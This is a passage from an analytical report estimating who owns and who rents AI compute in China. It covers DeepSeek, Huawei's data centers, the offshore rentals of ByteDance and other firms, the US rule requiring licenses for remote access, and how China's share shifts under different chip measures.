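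### DeepSeek next to the platforms and American labs

| Firm | H100e at the end of 2025 | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6,000–28,000 | Compute it had access to |
| Baidu | 22,000–105,000 | Chips owned in mainland China, except smuggled ones |
| Alibaba | 66,000–216,000 | Same as Baidu |
| Tencent | 81,000–217,000 | Same as Baidu |
| ByteDance | 77,000–321,000 | Same as Baidu |
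| xAI | 550,000–700,000 | Compute used |
| OpenAI | 1,250,000–2,190,000 | Compute used |

Even the top of DeepSeek's estimated range is only about half of Baidu's central estimate and a seventh of ByteDance's. OpenAI had at least 45 times as much compute as DeepSeek. It is also uncertain who owns the chips DeepSeek uses. *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* (Amanda Liang, 2026) suggests that the lab was still renting at least some of its compute in June 2026. An "allocation" of Huawei chips could also mean that Huawei owns the chips and DeepSeek uses them.

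DeepSeek could soon move up this table. Its first funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a second round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026. Huawei's Horinger campus cost an estimated $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or $79,000 per H100e, including buildings. At that price, $16 billion would buy about 200,000 H100e, roughly the central estimate of ByteDance's holdings at the end of 2025. DeepSeek won't spend all of it on chips, and the minutes describe Huawei's production capacity as the main constraint on its newest systems.

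### Huawei's own data centers

Huawei sells most of its Ascend chips but keeps some for its own data centers and rents out computing power through its cloud business. Its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei as the owner of the chips.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for Ulanqab. It leaves out one of the campus's three zones because that zone has too little cooling for modern AI servers. The other two have four finished buildings with a capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers showed that three of the four were running.

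The conversion from megawatts to chips is based on two assumptions: that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the wider Horinger area, and that the occupied racks hold the chips Huawei was selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the campus could easily have half as much compute as the headline figure.

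| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

Only the first building was running at the end of 2025, so 19,000 H100e is the right figure to compare with the platforms' holdings. The last building adds a lot of power but relatively little compute. Epoch AI expects it to hold Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, and Epoch's figures imply that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100e.

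Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: a site at Ulanqab that ByteDance may own, and Huawei's campus at Wuhu. If Huawei owns the chips at Wuhu as well as those at Horinger, its two campuses had at least 160,000 H100e in late 2026, around 5% of China's total, which would make it comparable to the big platforms. But Horinger had used only about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, so other owners must have most of Huawei's output.

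Other Chinese chip designers also own some compute, though much less. Moore Threads has deployed a cluster of 10,000 of its own cards and is developing one with 100,000, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026). If its cards have the average computing power of those from the smaller designers in ChinaTalk's count, 10,000 of them equal about 1,900 H100e.

### Meituan, Moonshot and Zhipu

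Meituan, a food delivery company, may have about as much compute as DeepSeek. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It didn't name the chip but said each had less memory than an H800. This rules out the Ascend 910C, so Cunningham concludes the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar. If so, the cluster had about 17,000 H100e.

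Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, so 50,000 910Bs would have needed about 33 days to train it on 35 trillion tokens. Unlike DeepSeek's cost figure, Meituan's disclosure directly gives the size of the cluster, though Meituan could be renting some or all of the chips.

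The independent labs Moonshot and Zhipu rent most of their compute, and Moonshot gets part of it abroad. Renting makes sense for labs of this size because they need fairly little compute for training. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could do the final training run for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about five days. At 2.5 H100e per GB300, a lab with 7,000 H100e could do the same run in 90 days.

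The final run may be a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Multiplying the run's compute by five and spreading it over a year gives at least 8,600 H100e, under half a percent of China's stock. These figures are theoretical, because Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained on, and they exclude the chips used to serve users. They still suggest that China could have a dozen labs training competitive models with only a small share of the national total.

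### State-backed data centers and telecom operators

The largest group of unknown owners probably has ties to the state. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the central government encourages cities to build AI computing centers ahead of demand, and that more than 30 cities were doing so by late 2025. Large technology firms and state-owned companies lead the projects. Two years earlier, China already had 60 "intelligent computing centers", 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

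Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity prices by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. Newer guidelines require any data center with government support to use only Chinese chips and to replace foreign ones in unfinished projects. State-backed centers therefore probably hold many of the Huawei chips that the four platforms don't own, which total about 590,000 H100e in the central case.

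The telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom belong in the same group. All three have data centers at Wuhu, next to Huawei's, and China Telecom shares a site in Guangdong with Alibaba. They run networks and clouds nationwide, so they could plausibly own more compute than DeepSeek.

Official totals don't show how much of the stock the state holds, and they are difficult to compare. Tao gives 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. The official figure for the end of that year was 1,590 exaflops, about twice as much, while IDC had projected only 1,037. If both Tao's figure and the official one use 16-bit precision, China would have had to add about 800,000 H100e in six months, but in all of 2025 its chip designers supplied only about 600,000 and smugglers an estimated 480,000. The later total probably counts machines that the earlier one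 excluded.

Government targets have the same problem. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives a goal of 105 exaflops of AI compute for 2025, less than a seventh of what officials had already reported by June. The goal was probably measured at 32-bit precision, which Hanso says is also used for the national target of 300 exaflops for all computing.

Whether these holdings make China's compute less concentrated depends on what counts as one owner. If 60 centers shared the 590,000 H100e of Huawei chips equally, each would have fewer than 10,000. But if the Chinese state counts as a single owner, it could well be the largest in the country.

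### Scattered chips and idle chips

China's compute seems to be spread over many sites. Amanda Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centers on Epoch AI's list were in China. Ulanqab, Horinger, Wuhu and Alibaba's Zhangbei site together have a little over 300,000 H100e, about a tenth of what Chinese firms own. The rest must be in smaller data centers or in large ones that analysts haven't identified. By comparison, Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

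Scattered chips are less useful for training one large model. Different makers' chips are also hard to combine because they use different software, number formats and connections. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several Chinese brands of chip. The smaller clusters can still run finished models and experiments, which leaves the large Ascend clusters free for the main training runs.

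Liang reportedly made a similar complaint about the labs. In The Low Down's translation, he tells investors that too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, which spreads resources thin and is "somewhat wasteful". He expects only three or four serious competitors to remain.

There is less evidence about how many chips are idle. ChinaTalk's figure of 20% in use at any moment is an assumption. The 76% occupancy rate around Horinger measures the share of racks that are full, not how much the servers are used. Tao adds that many of the new data centers in western China mainly do ordinary computing and storage, so an empty or little-used building there doesn't necessarily mean that AI chips are idle.

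### The share outside the four platforms

The four platforms own about 519,000 H100e in the central case, excluding smuggled chips. The low end of the combined range is about 370,000 if the errors in the four estimates are independent. A reasonable high end is 760,000, which assumes that the platforms bought half of Huawei's output.

Smuggled chips widen the range. The table assumes that the platforms have none of the estimated 660,000 H100e in the low case, half in the high case, and 38% in the central case, the same as their share of all other chips.

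| Thousand H100e, end of 2025 | Platforms low | Central | Platforms high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' legal and Chinese-made chips | 370 | 519 | 760 |
| Platforms' smuggled chips | 0 | 250 | 330 |
| Platforms' total | 370 | 769 | 1,090 |
| All Chinese owners | 2,030 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| **Share outside the four platforms** | **82%** | **62%** | **46%** |

Other owners therefore hold between 45% and 80% of China's stock, or about 1.26 million H100e in the central case. DeepSeek, Huawei's Horinger campus and Meituan account for at most 64,000 of this total, even if Meituan had its whole cluster by the end of 2025 and owned every chip in it.

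## How much compute do Chinese firms rent abroad, and which firms rent it?

Chinese firms rent roughly 1 million H100e outside mainland China, about half as much as they own at home. The true figure could be as low as just over 500,000 or as high as nearly 2 million, and the estimate may include some compute that was not yet running. ByteDance is almost certainly the largest renter, and it may use more compute abroad than it owns in China.

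### Why rented chips are easy to count twice

In its ownership data, Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them and doesn't list the tenants. A chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle therefore counts as Oracle's, and one it rents from a small Asian cloud company falls under "Other."

The compute that Chinese firms rent abroad is already in the world total. American firms owned 15.8 to 18.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's total for China, which includes rented chips, is 2.8 million. Adding the higher American figure to ChinaTalk's gives 20.8 million, more than the 20.2 million H100e that existed worldwide.

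American firms own eight or nine times as much compute as Chinese firms. To compare the countries by use, the chips that Chinese firms rent must be subtracted from their owners' totals and added to the Chinese total. If American firms owned all of these chips, the ratio would fall to about five. The real ratio is a little higher because Asian and European companies own some of them.

### ChinaTalk's simulation

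ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms' offshore compute at 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that varies the size of each known project and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

The inputs vary a lot in quality. The range for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, is narrow because its number of GPUs is confirmed. The ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia are less certain. For data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and other reports. The biggest variable is the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

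ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives wider limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million, removing the frontier labs' compute leaves 11 million, and sorting through the chips with no named owner leaves 9 million. Chinese firms can't be renting all 9 million, because that would leave nothing for other cloud customers.

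King thinks the real number is probably close to the lower limit, which is the sum of reported rentals. That is within ChinaTalk's range, but both estimates rely on press reports about many of the same projects, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

In June 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues believed that ByteDance was Oracle's largest GPU customer, though OpenAI has since overtaken it. They thought ByteDance had a few sizeable deals with Oracle in the United States, notably in Northern Virginia, but that most of the growth was in Southeast Asia. Most of Oracle's GPUs there are widely believed to serve ByteDance. Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview about American export rules, that ByteDance was also a top customer of Google's cloud business.

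Ontiveros and colleagues expected the two companies' largest joint cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, needs about 2,258 watts including its surrounding equipment and counts as about 2.5 H100e:

- 600 megawatts of IT power: 266,000 B300s, or 660,000 H100e
- 700 megawatts of IT power: 310,000 B300s, or 775,000 H100e
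- The same range, if it includes cooling: perhaps 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100e

These are planned sizes, and much less was running at the end of 2025. The best public evidence is Epoch AI's timeline for the Nusajaya campus in Johor. ByteDance is by far the largest customer of DayOne, which operates the campus, and Oracle is the second largest. The owner of the chips is unknown, so the connection to the Oracle cluster is only an inference.

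| Date | IT power running (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 50 | 34,000 |
| January 2026 | 240 | 282,000 |
| October 2026 | 473 | 584,000 |

If Nusajaya is the planned cluster, it had less than half of the 625,000 H100e in January 2026 and nearly all by October. Epoch AI counted four buildings as running because they looked complete, so the January figure may be slightly too high.

Oracle's total holding also limits how big the cluster could have been. Oracle owned just over 1 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, including at least 250,000 at Abilene for OpenAI. A Johor cluster of 625,000 H100e would have been most of the rest.

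Oracle has been expanding nearby too. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan (Correct)* (2025) reported that Oracle would be the only tenant at DayOne sites on the Indonesian island of Batam with room for at least 120 megawatts. At Nusajaya's ratio of compute to power, that would support about 150,000 H100e. Bloomberg didn't say who would use that compute.

### ByteDance's smaller suppliers

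ByteDance also rents from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report about a plan for around 500 Blackwell systems with 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. These would equal about 90,000 H100e and cost more than $2.5 billion.

When the plan became public, Aolani told reporters that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is 4% of the planned spending, and would have bought 3,000 to 4,000 H100s at 2024 prices. The Decoder reports that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claims over them.

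In Norway, ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s, equal to about 5,800 H100e, from the British neocloud Nscale. This was a small deal for ByteDance, but *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance provided nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales. The contract was with a Singapore-based ByteDance unit called Spring, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nscale's prospectus mentioned Spring only in an appendix and didn't name ByteDance. Even a careful reader could have missed that Nscale's main customer was Chinese, so ChinaTalk has good reason to allow for undiscovered rentals.

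### Tencent, Alibaba and the projects without numbers

Tencent's largest known rental is a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which describes the deal, also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have tried to get restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

No published chip count exists for Alibaba. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

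The projects with numbers are enough for a rough test of ChinaTalk's total:

| Renter | Supplier | Planned or contracted (H100e) | Probably running in early 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor | 625,000 | up to 282,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 90,000 | 3,000–4,000 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 37,500 | unknown |
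| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, Johor | unknown | unknown |
| Total of known figures | | about 758,000 | up to 292,000 |

The planned total in this table would reach ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million if missing rentals added another third. The total already running would reach it only if the missing rentals were two and a half times as large as that total. ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore probably too high for the end of 2025, unless Chinese firms were renting a great deal from clouds that nobody has reported on. It is more believable for late 2026, after Nusajaya had doubled in size.

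ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use these chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centers. This objection seems weak, because training needs fast connections among the chips in a cluster, and the distance between the cluster and its users matters much less. One of ChinaTalk's readers made a similar point and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

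### ByteDance's share with rented chips included

In the central case, ByteDance owned about 14% of the compute in China, excluding smuggled chips. The table adds a low and a high case for the compute it rents. In the low case, ByteDance rents half of Nusajaya's January 2026 capacity plus the chips already running at Aolani and Nscale, and all Chinese firms together rent 600,000 H100e, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. In the high case, ByteDance rents all 625,000 H100e planned for the Oracle cluster, and the total for all Chinese firms is ChinaTalk's median.

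| Thousand H100e | Chips in China only | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's chips in China | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| ByteDance's rented chips abroad | – | 150 | 625 |
| **ByteDance's total** | **194** | **344** | **819** |
| All Chinese firms' chips in China | 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| All Chinese firms' rented chips abroad | – | 600 | 1,026 |
| **Total for all Chinese firms** | **1,370** | **1,970** | **2,396** |
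| **ByteDance's share** | **14%** | **17%** | **34%** |

If the totals include Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, and ByteDance has none of them, the three shares fall to 10%, 13% and 27%.

Including rented chips also makes ByteDance's lead over Tencent more certain. Counting only chips in China, that lead depends on the Huawei chips at Ulanqab, which ByteDance may own. With rented chips, ByteDance would have about 280,000 H100e in the low case even without that campus. Tencent would have about 190,000, including its Japanese deal. Tencent could still be ahead if it has large unreported rentals.

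ByteDance's spending points toward the high case. It reportedly spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025. Subtracting a generous estimate of its legal purchases in China leaves about $9.7 billion, enough to rent about 650,000 H100e for a year at $1.70 an hour each, the rate OpenAI seems to have paid. But that is hard to reconcile with how much compute Oracle owned and how much was running at Nusajaya, so some of the money may have paid for capacity that arrived later. The true figure for the end of 2025 is probably between the two cases.

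Even in the high case, ByteDance's compute would be comparable only to that of Oracle, the smallest of the five American hyperscalers, although Ontiveros and colleagues describe ByteDance as using GPUs on a scale comparable to American hyperscalers in general. ByteDance would have more compute than xAI used, but much less than Meta owned.

### From legal rentals to a license requirement

American rules treated buying and renting very differently until November 2026.

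| Period | A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary buys advanced chips | A Chinese firm rents them abroad |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2025 | License needed | No license needed |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | License needed, but exporters were unsure | No license needed |
| From May 31, 2026 | License needed, as BIS confirmed | No license needed |
| From November 19, 2026 | License needed | License needed above about 760 H100e, with an exemption for recommendation systems |

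Chinese firms were free to rent compute abroad because BIS did not treat providing computing power through a cloud as an export. It issued that opinion in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed with their owner, and the customer received only the results of the calculations. In May 2026, King reported that licenses limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, but that the same customer could rent any number of the more powerful Blackwells.

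After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on May 31, 2026, ByteDance's subsidiaries could not buy Blackwells without a license, but Oracle and Aolani could still buy them and rent them to ByteDance. The guidance confirmed a license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023. Exporters had become unsure about it in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that had absorbed it. BIS added that legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

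The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed this gap. It requires exporters to get a license if they know that a data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The government will judge applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 at 8-bit precision has 1,979 × 8, or 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, which implies nearly the same threshold. Nscale's small cluster in Norway has more than seven times the threshold amount.

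Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so operators can't avoid it simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for another customer and later switched to a Chinese one.

For rentals that began before the rule, BIS gives operators 90 days to get a license, or until February 17, 2027. Operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Even if BIS has little power over chips already installed, a cloud company that depends on Nvidia can't easily risk losing future deliveries.

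The exemption for commercial recommendation systems could matter a lot to ByteDance, since TikTok uses one to choose videos for its users. ByteDance hasn't disclosed how much of its rented compute it uses for recommendations. The rule may also not cover its rentals in Northern Virginia, because BIS describes the rule as covering exports to overseas data centers.

Faisal reports that Moonshot quickly canceled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the rule came out. At $1.70 an hour per H100e, that money would have paid for about 10,000 H100e for a year, slightly more than the minimum of 8,600 estimated earlier for developing its Kimi K3 model. A large platform could probably replace that much compute with its own chips, but for a lab of Moonshot's size, losing it could delay a new model.

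Nscale must now apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. Malaysia's government is preparing an advisory for data center operators. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

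## Do the shares change if chips are measured another way?

China's share of the world's AI compute rises from about 10% to about 18% if we compare chips by how fast they fetch data from memory instead of by peak arithmetic speed. The four big platforms' share of China's own stock is also higher in other units, at about half instead of 38%. The ranking of American firms barely changes.

### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

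An accelerator has to fetch a model's numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so its speed is limited both by how many operations it can do per second and by its memory bandwidth, which is how much data it can fetch per second. H100e measures only operations per second.

To write one token of an answer with a hypothetical model of 40 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, a chip fetches all 40 billion bytes and does about two operations with each. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the fetching takes 12 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds. When the chip reads a prompt, it handles many tokens at once and uses each number it fetches many times, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

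| Task, at peak speed | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one answer | 84 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second |
| Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

The H20 generates text slightly faster because its memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, but it processes input text almost seven times more slowly. Training also processes huge batches of text together, so its speed depends mostly on arithmetic.

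ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users. That depends on how many users share a chip, because the chip can fetch the model's weights once for all of them. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, and each user needs two operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes its limit at about 37 simultaneous users. For the H100, that happens at about 295. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip must fetch each user's history separately.

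### The H20s by bandwidth

By arithmetic, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold in China equal 224,000 H100s. By bandwidth, they equal eight times as many:

1,495,000 × (4.0 ÷ 3.35) = 1.79 million

No other major chip changes nearly as much. The table uses the manufacturers' rated bandwidth, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists for the H100 and B200. The 910C's figure comes from an Epoch AI comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The 910B's figure is half the 910C's, because a 910C combines two processors similar to the 910B.

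| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth ÷ arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Applying these ratios to China's stock raises it from 2.0 million to about 3.9 million H100 equivalents, with smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers left at their original H100e values. That is 18% of the world total if chips elsewhere have, on average, the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as the H100. China's share would be 15% if those chips had 20% more bandwidth, and 21% if they had 20% less.

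The comparison of 2024 purchases changes too. Measured by arithmetic speed, ByteDance and Tencent each bought less than a sixth as much compute as Meta. Measured by memory bandwidth, the Hoppers each of the two bought equal 275,000 H100s, which puts them about level with Meta.

This advantage will probably shrink, because legal H20 sales have stopped. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 output to be the Ascend 950PR, a chip with only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 22 TB/s.

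### American firms by bandwidth

Amazon gains the most among the American owners when chips are measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 0.94 million H100s by arithmetic and 1.21 million by bandwidth, so its total rises from 2.5 million to about 2.8 million. Anthropic, which uses many of those chips, rises from 1.19 million to about 1.35 million.

Google probably loses some of its lead if chips are measured by memory bandwidth. Its TPUv7 has about the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed as an H100, but the previous model, the v6e, has 93% of an H100's arithmetic speed and only about half its bandwidth. If v6e chips made up half of Google's TPU compute, its total would fall from 5.0 million to about 4.0 million H100 equivalents. Microsoft would still be second, with about 3.5 million or somewhat more, depending on how many H200s it bought,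 because an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more bandwidth (4.8 TB/s).

### Epoch AI's inference index

Bandwidth isn't a complete measure of inference either. According to SemiAnalysis, when AI agents work through long tasks, their histories fill the chips' memory and the system has to move stored data between chips. Memory capacity and the links between chips then matter too.

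*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which measures memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

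Over the year, the world added 1.6 times the arithmetic capacity it had at the start and 3.6 times the inference capacity. The added chips therefore provided about 2.25 times as much inference capacity per H100e as the older stock (3.6 ÷ 1.6). As a result, H100e understates the inference capacity of firms that bought most of their chips recently, such as Oracle, relative to firms with older fleets.

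Direct tests show even larger differences. SemiAnalysis measured up to 65 times the performance of an H100 on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips, with both using 8-bit numbers. Each of those chips counts as only about 2.5 H100e. The measured ratio is much lower in less favorable settings. Performance also depends heavily on software. In another SemiAnalysis test, which Epoch AI cites, the same rack produced almost five times as many tokens with one serving program as with another.

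GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. Chinese firms can't legally import these chips, although they can rent some abroad. China's share of inference capacity could therefore be well below its 18% share of bandwidth.

Epoch AI hasn't settled that question. It doesn't mention Chinese chips in its summaries of the index and of the 4.6-fold growth, and it compares Huawei with Nvidia on arithmetic and bandwidth separately instead of using the index. The growth figure therefore isn't evidence about Chinese capacity.

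*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Google's TPUs and Amazon's new Trainium3 match or sometimes beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token. This doesn't directly change Amazon's estimated holding, which excludes Trainium3. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Trainium has historically been good for inference but less suitable for research, because researchers keep changing the model's design and need more flexible software. An H100e of Trainium2 may therefore have been worth less to a research team than an H100e of Nvidia chips.

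### How much of their rated performance do Huawei's chips deliver?

H100e is based on manufacturers' stated specifications, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. The 910C is also awkward to convert to H100e because it doesn't natively support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training. Epoch AI instead compares the 910C's 16-bit performance with the H100's.

Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. Meituan seems to have done better when it trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips. It says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, but it hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips.

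Cunningham uses assumptions to fill that gap. Huawei reported that about 6,000 of its chips ran at 30% of their peak arithmetic speed in a well-tuned training run. If failures, restarts and delays leave 40% to 75% of the time for useful work, a large cluster delivers 12% to 22% of its peak over the whole run.

Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does as much training as eight to ten 910Cs. Since a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, each 910C would be worth 0.25 to 0.31 H100e for training, rather than 0.77. Applying the same discount to all of Huawei's chips reduces China's total from 2.0 million H100e to about 1.6 million, or 8% of the world's.

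The discount is much smaller for inference. Cunningham estimates that one Blackwell chip can serve as many users as three to five Ascends, which makes an Ascend worth 0.5 to 0.83 H100e. The usual figure of 0.77 is near the top of that range. All of these ratios come from a model, not from side-by-side tests.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips and provides about 295 H100e, compared with 180 H100e in an Nvidia rack of 72 GB200s. But each Huawei chip can send only 0.4 TB/s to the others, less than half the rate of each Nvidia chip. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips will be harder to use well, because data traveling between distant chips has to share parts of the network.

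Little comparable evidence exists for Cambricon, T-Head and the other Chinese designers. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled chips, so a large cluster of them may be hard to keep running.

### Counting chips

China's share is much larger by chip count than by computing power. China's legal imports and domestic production came to 4.4 million chips by the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's accelerators but only 6.8% of the world's H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei would then make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4% as much computing power.

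Chip counts can mislead within one firm's supply too. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips and has a deal for up to a million TPUs. If these chips are Trainium2s and TPUv7s, a million TPUs can do more than three times as much arithmetic as a million Trainiums.

The table shows how the choice of unit changes the Chinese platforms' shares. It uses the central estimates of their holdings, which exclude smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. In the training row, Huawei's chips count at about a third of their rated arithmetic performance.

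| Measure | ByteDance | Tencent | Alibaba | Baidu | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (H100e) | 14% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 62% |
| Memory bandwidth | 19% | 17% | 11% | 4% | 49% |
| Arithmetic, with Huawei discounted for training | 17% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 51% |
| Number of chips | 15% | 13% | 15% | 6% | 51% |

The platforms have about half of the stock in each of the last three rows, largely because these measures all give less weight to Huawei's 910Cs, which the central estimates assign mostly to other owners. If the platforms actually own half of Huawei's chips, their share measured by arithmetic is already 55%, and changing the unit makes less difference.

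Alibaba catches up with ByteDance when chips are counted by number, because it has so many T-Head chips, which average only 0.15 H100e each. Alibaba's 13% share in the training row is probably too high, since T-Head's chips may need to be discounted as well.

### Counting megawatts

Outsiders can often observe a data center's power even when they have to guess which chips it contains. Measuring compute by power avoids that guess, but it treats an inefficient data center as equal to an efficient one with the same power.

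The choice of measure matters when comparing two Chinese campuses. Alibaba's Zhangbei site probably contains H20s, and the Ulanqab site, which ByteDance may own, probably contains 910Cs.

| Unit | Zhangbei | Ulanqab | Zhangbei ÷ Ulanqab |
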